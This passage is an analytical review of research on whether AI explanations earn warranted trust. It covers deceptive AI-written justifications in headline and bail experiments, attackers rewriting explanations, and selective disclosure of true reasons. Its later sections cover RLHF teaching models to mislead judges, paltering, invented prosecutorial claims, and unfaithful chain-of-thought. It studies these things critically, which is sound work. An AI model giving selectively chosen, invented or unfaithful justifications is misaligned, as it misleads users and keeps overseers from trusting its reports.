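Expertise probably offers some protection, but not much. DHInsights (2026), a digital health news site, reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which lay people and primary care physicians judged images of skin lesions. Written explanations from a language model swayed the lay people more than the physicians. But the medical students in Khanna and colleagues' study did worse with explanations when the AI was wrong, and almost a third of the evaluators in the competition were experts. Chen and colleagues suggest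 that experts might resist an AI's reasoning because they trust their own knowledge, or accept it because it uses the jargon of their field. Both seem likely, and the same expert might do either at different times.

### An experiment that could settle it

An experiment to separate the information in a justification from its persuasive force would need a control text that is equally long and polished but contains nothing relevant to the answer. If real justifications and control texts raised acceptance equally, the effect would be persuasion. If real justifications raised acceptance of right answers by more, the difference would measure what readers had learned from them. Participants should include both experts and novices, and each should work on some tasks whose answers they can check and some whose answers they can't, giving their own answer first each time. They should have enough money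 at stake to make checking worthwhile.

The experiment would also have to be much larger than most of these. Raising acceptance of right answers by five percentage points more than acceptance of wrong ones would be a useful effect for a justification to have. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, with acceptance rates near one half, researchers would need about 3,100 judgements of right answers and 3,100 of wrong ones in each group, and more if each person's judgements resemble one another. Palod and colleagues had about 100 of each.

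This helps explain why researchers often make half of the AI's answers wrong. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, each group would have to make about 62,000 judgements to produce 3,100 judgements of wrong answers. But readers who meet one error in every 20 answers may check less than readers who meet one in every two, so making half the answers wrong could change the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure. Logs from a working product could supply enough judgements if its owner were willing to withhold justifications from randomly chosen users and later establish which answers were right.

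None of these experiments made the AI worse partway through, so none tested whether trust was warranted. A study that tested this would also have to withhold feedback on the answers and use readers who knew too little to judge the answers themselves. Those readers could then notice the change only through the justifications.

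## Are deliberately deceptive justifications believed?

Most of the wrong answers described so far began as a model's own mistakes. Unlike a mistaken system, someone who sets out to deceive can choose which falsehood to argue for, produce several justifications and keep the best, and leave out anything that would reveal the deception. If they succeed completely, their justifications look just like an honest system's and don't help a reader judge whether the answer is right. In the experiments on this question, the deceivers are the researchers, even where a language model wrote the justifications.

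### A biased classifier with respectable reasons

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) reports an early test using bail decisions. An American judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether that person will flee or commit another crime. The researchers asked 47 law students which facts a program making this prediction should use. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and most wanted it to consider past jail terms and past failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a classifier that did the opposite.

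Next they generated three explanations of the classifier, each a list of if-then rules that imitated it. Each explanation had a *fidelity* of 97 to 99 percent, meaning its rules matched the classifier's predictions for nearly all defendants. High fidelity doesn't make an explanation faithful, because rules can reach the same predictions from different facts. For example, if a classifier labels everyone from one ethnic group risky, and that group makes up the entire population of one district and lives nowhere else, a rule about the district would match every prediction without mentioning ethnicity. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way.

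In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's real rules or one of the explanations. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's real rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
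| Explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so 9.1 percent is one student, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The classifier was the same in every group, so its trustworthiness can't have caused the extra trust. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes, but this evidently did not prevent the extra trust.

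The students sensibly checked the rules for race and gender, but they couldn't tell from the rules what had been left out. Another six students could explore the classifier interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result fits the view that a justification deserves trust only to the extent that its reader can check it. The result also depended on a tool that gave accurate answers, which a deceiver has no reason to provide.

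### False labels and false reasons

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry et al., 2025) tested deceptive justifications written by a language model. In the study, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines, some real and some fabricated, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating each headline, they saw feedback from an AI and could change their rating. The feedback labeled the headline true or false, and some participants also saw a reason for the label. About half of the feedback was deceptive, labeling true headlines false or false ones true.

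GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the reasons by completing sentences such as "This is FALSE because". The researchers had it write several for each headline and kept those that an automatic filter ranked highest. One real headline reported that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland. The honest reason for believing it was that he had been in Poland in March. The deceptive reason for doubting it was that he had visited only troops in Germany who might later go to Poland.

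The ratings below come from adding up the paper's regression coefficients. The starting beliefs are estimates based on how far people's ratings moved.

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | about 2.0 | about 3.25 | 1.25 |
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Correct label and a reason | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
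| Wrong label and a reason | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

After seeing a wrong label and a deceptive reason for it, people found false headlines slightly more believable than true ones. But the label alone caused about two thirds of the change in ratings. Adding the reason moved the average rating by another quarter of a point, up for false headlines and down for true ones.

Danry and colleagues give larger figures for the effect of the reasons: 0.32 for false headlines (p = .009) and −0.72 for true ones (p = .0001). These are interaction terms, which measure differences between effects. To find out how much a deceptive reason lowered belief in a true headline, compared with a wrong label alone, one has to add four coefficients:

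−0.07 + 0.22 + 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.25

The effect on true headlines is therefore about a third of the size that the paper's wording suggests.

Adding reasons to correct labels also widened the difference in belief between true and false headlines by 0.22 points, while deceptive reasons narrowed it by 0.50. At those rates, adding reasons would improve people's beliefs overall as long as fewer than about 31 percent of the labels were wrong. This is not very reassuring if the deceiver chooses when to lie, because a fact-checking service could give honest reasons for a thousand headlines and a deceptive reason for one headline in the week before an election.

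The result also didn't extend to trivia. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, discusses how another 610 people rated statements such as "The black box in a plane is black". Changing a correct label to a wrong one moved their ratings by 1.19 points for false statements and 1.38 for true ones, compared with 0.71 and 1.01 for false and true headlines. But adding reasons had no significant further effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so accept a label without needing a reason. If they are right, reasons matter most when readers already have a view that conflicts with the label. This counts against the idea that an empty or false reason has most influence over people with no opinion of their own.

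### Does deception beat honesty?

In the 2025 paper, people changed their ratings more after seeing deceptive explanations than honest ones, and the paper concludes that deceptive explanations are more persuasive. But people already leaned towards the truth, so honest explanations had less room to change their ratings. For example, someone who rates a false headline at 2 on the five-point scale can move only one point towards "definitely false" but three points towards "definitely true".

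The same group came to a different conclusion in an abstract, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just As Convincing As Honest* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022). They had 128 people judge 14 headlines and scored the participants' accuracy from 0 to 100 percent. Honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 points on average, and deceptive ones lowered it by about 24. Whether participants thought the fact-checker was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

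The table compares how far people moved in each experiment with how far they could have moved.

| Experiment | Headlines | Feedback with a reason | Possible change | Actual change | Share of possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (points) | False | Honest | 1.0 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 2025 (points) | False | Deceptive | 3.0 | 0.68 | 23% |
| 2025 (points) | True | Honest | 1.75 | 0.54 | 31% |
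| 2025 (points) | True | Deceptive | 2.25 | 0.94 | 42% |
| 2022 (percent) | False | Honest | 37.3 | 16.6 | 45% |
| 2022 (percent) | False | Deceptive | 62.7 | 36.9 | 59% |
| 2022 (percent) | True | Honest | 46.9 | 30.8 | 66% |
| 2022 (percent) | True | Deceptive | 53.1 | 11.4 | 21% |

In the 2025 experiment, limited room for change could explain why deception had more effect on false headlines, because honest feedback produced a larger share of the change possible in its direction. For true headlines, deception produced the larger share, so limited room doesn't explain that result. The pattern is reversed in the 2022 experiment. These are rough calculations from averages, but they don't support a general rule that lies persuade better than the truth.

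The particular headlines and reasons probably matter more. In the Poland example, the deceptive reason contradicts the headline, but the honest reason barely supports it, since a president can visit Poland without meeting any troops. An honest fact-checker with better reasons might have done at least as well as the deceiver.

### What protected people

Danry and colleagues classed a reason as logically valid if it would prove the label correct, assuming the reason was true. For example, "The Florida House did not pass a bill creating an election police force" is a valid reason for calling a headline about that bill false, even though the House did pass the bill. One invalid reason supported a fabricated story that Anthony Fauci, the American infectious disease official, had won the Nobel Peace Prize. The reason given was that he had received an honour for his research on HIV, with no mention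 of the prize.

People believed false headlines less when the deceptive reason was invalid (p = .02), by about 0.23 points according to the published coefficients. Validity made no significant difference for true headlines. The researchers hope that teaching people to spot bad logic would protect them. They may be right, but this evidence is weak. There were only 11 false headlines, and seven had invalid deceptive reasons. One of the seven reported that former vice president Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay, which most people would doubt whatever reason they read. The published table also lists 11,780 ratings, the total for participants with and without reasons, although the text says the analysis covers only those who saw reasons. If the table is right, some of the difference comes from people who never saw the reasons.

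An exploratory analysis in the 2024 version of the paper points the same way. The researchers asked GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, to estimate how much the public would think each reason supported its label. Deceptive reasons with higher estimates changed beliefs more, whereas estimates of whether people would think the reasons true were not significantly related to belief change. Longer deceptive reasons were less effective at making people doubt true headlines, by about 0.03 points per word. Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer justifications made people more confident in an answer. Perhaps a longer lie gives readers more chances to notice something wrong, but with so few headlines, the result could easily reflect a few unusual texts.

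Participants who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking were not significantly better at resisting wrong labels, whether or not the labels came with reasons. The test consisted of three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Three questions are a crude measure, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

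Self-rated knowledge of the subject didn't help much either, but the paper overstates the problem when it suggests that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be *more* likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation (β = 0.18, p = .02). That coefficient is another interaction term, and adding the relevant coefficients shows that knowledge did not backfire. With a deceptive explanation, people one standard deviation above average in self-rated knowledge believed false headlines about 0.05 points less than average participants did. With a correct label and no explanation, the difference was 0.11 points.

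### Wrong answers in an expert's voice

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) treat deceptive justifications as a security problem. They imagine an attacker who can't change an AI's answers but can change how it explains them, for example by intercepting the text before it reaches the user. In their experiment, 205 people each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answer and explanation. The answer was wrong for 30 questions and right for 10. Participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

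A language model wrote the explanations in assigned styles, which varied in reasoning (an analogy or a series of steps, for example), evidence (such as citations or a formal proof), tone (neutral, flattering or sympathetic) and format (plain or visually emphasised). The researchers used other models to remove explanations that didn't follow the assigned style or seemed especially unconvincing.

Their main measure is the *trust miscalibration gap*:

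gap = average trust with an adversarial explanation − average trust with a benign explanation

A positive gap means that people trust the adversarial version more, and a gap of zero means that they trust both versions equally. Fan and colleagues report nearly identical trust in wrong answers (4.53) and right ones (4.59), a gap of −0.06 that is not statistically significant.

Those averages cover only the ratings that participants said the explanation had decided, about 65 percent of the total. Participants gave this reason as they rated the answer, and someone who recognised an error would naturally say that they had relied on their own knowledge instead. Participants who said this gave wrong answers an average of 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Leaving out these ratings removes many of the cases in which someone caught the mistake. Across all ratings, wrong answers averaged about 4.43 and right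 ones about 4.81, a gap of roughly −0.37. So participants could tell right answers from wrong ones a little, but on average they still rated the wrong ones above the middle of the scale.

The experiment also doesn't show how much trust the persuasive writing added. That would require showing people the same wrong answer with and without it. The researchers instead compared wrong answers with right ones written in the same styles, so the gap in scores mainly measures how badly people distinguish the two. No group saw the answers without explanations either, so wrong answers might have scored just as well without them.

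The comparisons between styles come closer to testing persuasion. Explanations that cited sources or statistics were trusted more than plain ones in almost every subject, and neutral explanations were generally trusted more than flattering or sympathetic ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations work best when they resemble ordinary expert communication. This fits the earlier experiment on predicting grades and incomes, in which neutral wording raised reliance most clearly.

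Their ranking of particular combinations of styles is less reliable. The ten most effective had gaps of 0.49 to 0.91, but there were 126 possible combinations, each with about 45 ratings for wrong answers and 15 for right ones on average. With so few ratings and so many combinations, some would have large gaps by chance.

The kind of question made a bigger difference:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
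|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |

On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones. On hard questions, and on questions in medicine and business, they trusted wrong answers slightly more. Readers who couldn't judge the answers at all should trust both equally, so the extra trust in wrong answers needs another explanation. Exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, and in these subjects the wrong options may have sounded more plausible than the right ones.

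The youngest participants and those without a bachelor's degree also distinguished wrong answers from right ones less well than others did. The gap was −0.19 for participants without a bachelor's degree, −0.56 for those with one and −0.59 for those with a master's. It was −0.14 for participants aged 18 to 24 and larger in every older group. It reached −1.07 among those aged 65 or over, but that group had only five people. Age and education are hard to separate because some participants came from a university and many of the youngest had probably not finished their degrees.

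Fan and colleagues also list people who already trusted AI strongly among the most vulnerable. These participants rated wrong answers relatively high, at 4.61 on average, but they rated right answers 5.78. Their gap of −1.17 means that they distinguished the two much better than most participants did. They trusted both kinds of answer more, which makes them easier to deceive, but the gap measures a different problem, the failure to tell wrong answers from right ones.

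### Persuasion and trust in the system

Current models are much better writers than GPT-3. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. So the headline experiment may well understate how persuasive a deceptive justification could now be.

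But persuading someone is different from gaining their trust. A person might donate to a charity because a chatbot made a good case for it, and still not trust the chatbot's medical advice. Successful persuasion also doesn't show that anyone was deceived, since true arguments persuade people too. To find out whether a justification raises trust in a system, researchers have to measure whether people become more willing to rely on that system for something else.

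In the main experiment, people who reported more trust in the AI were swayed more by wrong labels, but the extra effect of deceptive reasons was no larger for them than for other participants. This is weak evidence that reasons and trust influence people separately, because participants reported their trust after the task, and being swayed may have increased their trust rather than the other way round.

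Fan and colleagues found that whether the previous answer had been right or wrong changed trust in the current one by only about 0.01 points on average. General trust in AI also barely changed over the experiment. About 10 percent of participants went from somewhat trusting AI to being neutral, and about 11 percent went the other way. Three quarters of the answers they had just seen were wrong, but nobody had told them which. The deceptive explanations don't seem to have made people trust AI more, but they may have kept people from noticing that they should trust it less, which would also make their trust unwarranted.

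There is little evidence on what happens when people discover the deception. Danry and colleagues told participants at the end that some of the feedback had been "simply deceptive", but participants had already completed the trust survey, straight after the rating task, so it can't show how they reacted to the news. Fan and colleagues say that trust falls as people detect more attacks, from an average of 4.1 after one detection to nearly 2.0 after ten in a row. However, they count an attack as detected whenever someone rates their trust at 3 or below. A person who distrusts every answer will therefore be counted as detecting many attacks in a row and will then give another low rating, whether or not they have detected anything.

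An experiment could settle this by letting people rely on a deceptive justification, telling them it was deceptive, and then showing them honest justifications from the same system and from a different one. They would have good reason to trust the deceptive system less. If they also stopped believing the other system, the deception would have made an honest system less useful, because they would reject correct answers.

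## How true but selected reasons can mislead

Many of the deceptive justifications in those experiments contained a false statement, which a careful reader could in principle have caught. A justification can also mislead when every statement in it is true, because a system can show only the considerations that favour its answer. Checking each statement won't reveal the considerations it left out.

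### Three reviews out of ten

Suppose an assistant's hotel recommendations are right half the time. For each hotel, it has read ten independently written reviews. Each review has a 60 percent chance of being favourable if the recommendation is right and a 40 percent chance if it is wrong. Whenever at least three reviews are favourable, the assistant picks three of the favourable ones at random and quotes them accurately.

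A favourable review is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the recommendation is right. A reader who takes the three quotations as a fair sample therefore calculates:

likelihood ratio = 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375

confidence = 3.375 ÷ (3.375 + 1) ≈ 77 percent

But she has learned only that at least three of the ten reviews were favourable, which is usually true of the wrong hotels too. The chance of finding fewer than three is:

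- if the recommendation is right: 0.4¹⁰ + (10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹) + (45 × 0.6² × 0.4⁸) ≈ 0.012
- if it is wrong: 0.6¹⁰ + (10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹) + (45 × 0.4² × 0.6⁸) ≈ 0.167

So the assistant can quote three favourable reviews for 98.8 percent of its right recommendations and 83.3 percent of its wrong ones. A reader who allows for the selection calculates:

likelihood ratio = 0.988 ÷ 0.833 ≈ 1.19

confidence = 1.19 ÷ (1.19 + 1) ≈ 54 percent

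Out of 100 recommendations, about 91 come with three quotations, and 49 of those are right. The reader who is 77 percent confident expects 70 of them to be right. The other nine lack at least one quotation and are wrong 93 percent of the time, so a missing quotation is the strongest evidence she could get, but it is easy to overlook.

The right conclusion also depends on how many reviews the assistant had to choose from.

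| Reviews read | Three favourable ones available, if right | Three favourable ones available, if wrong | Confidence after allowing for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6.4% | 77% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 68% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 83.3% | 54% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 50% |

The reader sees the same three quotations in every row. A language model can usually find far more than 20 things to say about a hotel, so three true points in its favour may be almost no evidence that the hotel is good.

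### Can scepticism force disclosure?

Economists call situations like this disclosure games, and their best-known result is reassuring. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who has several facts about his product. He can withhold facts but can't misreport them, and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something. In equilibrium, when each side responds as well as it can to the other, the salesman discloses everything relevant.

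If restaurants have hygiene grades from A to D, for example, a restaurant with an A gains by posting its certificate. Customers who see no certificate then infer a B or worse, so restaurants with a B gain by posting theirs. The same reasoning leads restaurants with a C to post, and customers end up assuming that any restaurant without a certificate has a D.

Several of the assumptions fail for people who use AI systems. A language model can state falsehoods, as one did to Steven Schwartz. Its user also doesn't know what information it could have shown her. If a chatbot doesn't mention noise at a hotel, it may be leaving out complaints or it may have no information about noise, so she can't conclude that the hotel is noisy. She also may not know whether the chatbot favours a sponsor's hotels, whereas buyers know that a salesman wants to sell.

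Readers also have limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* facts, and shows that in one equilibrium the salesman reports the *k* most favourable. The buyer assumes that everything the salesman left out is no better than the worst fact he reported. This prevents her from being too optimistic on average, but she still doesn't learn the missing facts.

Real people are less sceptical than Milgrom's buyer. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders withheld unfavourable information and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment in which senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. The senders expected receivers to become more suspicious about anything missing, but the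 receivers did not become more suspicious.

The experiment closest to the hotel example is in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026). In it, 414 students played a game with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. In a red urn, 45 percent of the balls were marked A and 10 percent were marked D, while in a yellow urn these figures were reversed. One player, the sender, saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of those balls to another player, the receiver. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red, and earned more for an accurate estimate. The sender earned more when the estimate was high.

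Suppose a receiver sees three A balls from a sender who always shows his best balls. If the sender had only three balls, she should be 99 percent sure that the urn is red. If he had ten, she should be 93 percent sure, because a yellow urn rarely produces three A balls in ten draws. If he had 50, she should be only 53 percent sure.

Senders showed better balls when they had more to choose from. With A counting as 4 and D as 1, the average grade of the balls they showed rose from 2.27 with three balls to 3.24 with ten and 3.54 with 50. Receivers became more sceptical as the number rose, but their estimates were still too high in every version of the game. They made these mistakes even though they knew how many balls the sender had and saw all of them after each round, while chatbot users seldom get either kind of information.

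Selection can help a reader who understands it. The theory predicts that receivers learn more when the sender picks three balls out of ten than when he has only three, but much less when he has 50. Farina and colleagues point out that forcing senders to show a fixed number of balls would achieve little when they have many, since they already show nearly as many as they can. By the same logic, a rule that AI systems must give three reasons would not stop them from giving the three most flattering ones.

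### Interpretations that fit the facts

A persuader doesn't need to hide anything. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study a persuader who offers an interpretation of facts that everyone already has. The receiver compares this interpretation with her own and adopts whichever makes the known facts more probable, given her prior beliefs.

In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. She assumes all the companies had the same chance of success, and before seeing the record she considers every value from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Her estimate of the next company's chance of success is therefore (successes + 1) ÷ (companies + 2), which is 4/7, or 57 percent. A persuader who wants her to invest suggests that something changed after the second failure and only the last three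 companies matter. The same formula then gives 4/5, or 80 percent.

She tests the two interpretations by asking how probable each makes the record, where θ is the chance of success:

- no change: ∫ θ³(1 − θ)² dθ = 1/60 ≈ 1.7 percent
- a change after the second company: ∫ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 ≈ 8.3 percent

The persuader's interpretation fits five times as well, so she adopts it, although in the example nothing had changed. The persuader could have much the same effect by saying only that the last three companies all succeeded, which is true.

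Her mistake is to ignore that he chose the turning point after seeing the record. Suppose she had thought beforehand that a change at that point had a 1 in 20 chance. The better fit would then raise the odds of a change from 1:19 to 5:19, a probability of about 21 percent, and her estimate would rise only to about 62 percent.

The main result is a trade-off between how well an interpretation fits the facts and how far it can shift the receiver's beliefs. An interpretation that makes the facts unsurprising gives her little reason to change her mind, which limits what a persuader can achieve. But if the true interpretation fits badly, as it often does when the facts depend heavily on chance, a false one can easily fit better. More data may not help, because a longer record gives the persuader more points at which to claim that something changed.

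This is a theory rather than an experiment, and it assumes people can't think of interpretations themselves. That assumption is more plausible for someone asking a chatbot about her blood tests than for someone asking about her own job. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also show that a persuader addressing several people does better if he can send each of them a private, tailored message, and a chatbot can do this in every conversation.

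Competition between persuaders may not solve the problem, because it pushes them towards interpretations that fit the facts so well that nobody learns much from those facts. Two-sided justifications could have this drawback, although participants judging hard science problems did at least as well with them as with any other kind.

### How training rewards persuasive reasons

A system can learn to select reasons in these ways without anyone designing it to. Companies commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the first model to score well on those predictions. If the raters can't tell whether an answer is right, a convincing wrong answer scores as well as a convincing right one, and training reinforces whatever made it convincing.

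Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training led these judges to approve more outputs, but it hardly increased how many were correct.

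| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Some of the persuasive arguments contained invented statistics. Others quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, and even judges who checked these quotes against the text found them hard to dismiss. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the resulting models misled people far less often.

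Later work has cast serious doubt on the size of this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and found that the model scoring the answers was never given the passage. The model writing the answers was given so little of it that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. That model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it learned to make its answers sound right.

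Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and they found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human judgements, and some of the improvement may have come from the newer model or from prompting it to reason before answering. But the result undermines the claim that ordinary training caused the problem. They still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

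Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that hiding the passage from the scoring model was realistic, because people with little time can't check long documents either. This defends a narrower claim than the original, but I think it is right and more useful. Being right is a good way to win approval from judges who can check an answer, but training may reward sounding right instead when they can't. As models take on harder problems, judges will be able to check a smaller share of their work.

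*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a shopping simulation where an assistant knew things about products that customers couldn't see. Before it was trained for customer satisfaction, a small Llama model said that a product had the feature a customer wanted in 87.5 percent of cases where it did and 11.8 percent of cases where it didn't. The model was therefore about 7.4 times as likely to make the claim when it was true as when it was false. After training, the rates were 97.8 and 67.9 percent, so the model was only about 1.4 times as likely to make the claim when it was true. More than 80 percent of the trained model's responses received the top satisfaction rating.

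Those claims were false, but training also increased *paltering*, or misleading people with true statements, by a reported 57.8 percent. For example, an AI might praise an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. After training, paltering was associated with nearly twice as much harm to evaluators' purchases as before, and with more harm than unverified claims. These results depend on another AI's judgement of what counted as paltering, and human raters often disagreed with each other about such labels. On two other sets of questions, paltering rose by only 7.9 and 4.1 percent.

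A system rewarded for persuasion can go beyond selecting true evidence and invent claims. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each model had a fixed list of evidence to choose from, and its reward depended on how far it moved a juror, played by another AI, towards conviction. With a sceptical juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument also tended to work, but the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest methods. Penalising dishonest methods and giving the models guidance on acceptable ones reduced the problem. The experiment can't show whether human jurors would have believed the invented claims.

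### Does a strategic justification require intent?

I would call a model's justifications strategic if their effect on readers explains why it gives those reasons rather than others. This can be true even if nobody chose the reasons for their effect. A shop might try different window displays and keep whichever sells most, without knowing why it works. In the same way, a model may give flattering reasons because such reasons earned approval during training, even if nothing in the model represents the reader's reaction.

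Liang and colleagues go further and describe a model's "effective intent", the outcomes it prioritises regardless of what its designers wanted. They found that their trained model still had much of the relevant information but reported it less faithfully. This suggests that a lack of information doesn't fully explain the model's reports, although it doesn't show that the model had a plan.

Wei and colleagues found signs that their prosecutor models did not always know which claims they had invented. When the models were asked whether their invented claims were true facts about the case, those that had trained longer were worse at recognising the inventions, and they did worse still in the middle of a trial. Asking a system whether its justification is honest may therefore reveal little, because the system may not notice the problem.

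Three favourable reviews out of ten justify 54 percent confidence whether the assistant is scheming or has picked up a habit. Intent does matter for detecting the problem. Wen and colleagues tried a method that examines a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

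People sometimes refuse to mislead even when they would benefit. In the urn experiment, a minority of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call this deception aversion. Training a model on approval alone does not reward such restraint.

### Choosing reasons for the reader's benefit

Every justification leaves something out, and readers usually want it to. The omissions undermine warranted trust when the assistant chooses considerations according to which side they favour. If the assistant quoted three of the ten reviews at random, its justification would be just as short, and a reader who saw three favourable ones would be right to be 77 percent confident. The assistant could also quote parents' reviews to someone travelling with children, as long as it would have quoted them whether or not they were favourable.

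A harder case is a system that selects one-sided reasons to lead someone to a conclusion that benefits her. Suppose a patient needs tablets for high blood pressure, and an assistant emphasises the risk of a stroke but leaves out a common, harmless side effect that might put her off taking them. Good intentions don't remove the incentive to do this. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that when persuaders compete, even one who wants people to hold correct beliefs often does better with an untrue interpretation, because the true one may fit the facts less well than a rival's.

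The best defence of such selection is that it may do little harm if the system is reliable. If the hotel assistant were right 95 percent of the time, a reader who took its three quotations at face value would be 98.5 percent confident that it was right, when she should be 95.8 percent confident. This error would rarely change where she stayed, but she would underestimate the chance of a mistake by almost two thirds, which could matter a great deal in a choice between medical treatments.

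The patient would have found the same selection of reasons just as convincing if the assistant had been wrong about the tablets. So her trust is unwarranted even if it leads her to the right decision, and she can't tell a well-meaning selection from a self-serving one. Whether steering her this way wrongs her is a separate question about the ethics of manipulation.

The assistant could often avoid the problem by saying how it chose its reasons. If it quoted three favourable reviews and added that six of the ten were favourable, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5⁶ ÷ 1.5⁴ = 2.25, and the reader should be 69 percent confident. If it added instead that those three were the only favourable ones, the ratio would be 1.5³ ÷ 1.5⁷ ≈ 0.2, and she should be 16 percent confident.

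## Do AI systems' justifications state their actual reasons?

An assistant that says how many of the ten reviews were favourable is describing what it found and how it chose, which helps the reader only if the description is true. The same applies to any justification meant to show how a system decides. Suppose a bank's AI recommends refusing a loan and cites the applicant's low income, but the deciding factor was her postcode. The refusal may still be correct, since she might have defaulted. But a loan officer who believes the justification will expect the system to approve her better-paid neighbour, whom it may also refuse because of the postcode.

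Whether a stated reason is the real one is therefore a separate question from whether the answer is right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can faithfully report the reasoning behind a mistake. All four combinations are possible:

| | Stated reason is the real one | Stated reason is not the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A model works out a triangle's perimeter by the steps it writes down | A model adds two numbers correctly but misdescribes how |
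| Answer is wrong | A model follows a professor's mistaken opinion and says so | A model follows the same opinion but cites the laws of chemistry |

Someone who can check an answer herself, as she might check a proof, may not care how the system reached it. Faithfulness matters when she wants to trust the way a system decides, because she is then relying on it for decisions she hasn't checked.

### What faithfulness requires

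Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a model's written reasoning to be faithful:

- *Causal relevance*: each step matters, so the model would not give the same answer if someone replaced the step with its opposite.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer depends on the steps, and not on something else to which the model has added steps afterwards.
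- *Completeness*: the steps include every important cause of the answer.
- *Soundness*: the steps meet the standards of good reasoning.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the others, as Barez and colleagues partly concede. A model that accurately reports its bad reasoning has still given a faithful account.

A model's answer can depend causally on something its explanation leaves out. Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. It can work out that the third side is 13 and the perimeter 30. But if the question also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may write the same steps about Pythagoras, copy 32 into the last one and never mention where the number came from.

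A reader judges whether a justification about triangles is plausible by comparing it with what she knows about triangles. To judge whether it is faithful, she would have to know something about the model that she can't learn from the text. A plausible justification is therefore no evidence of a faithful one, so researchers test faithfulness by changing something and observing what the model does.

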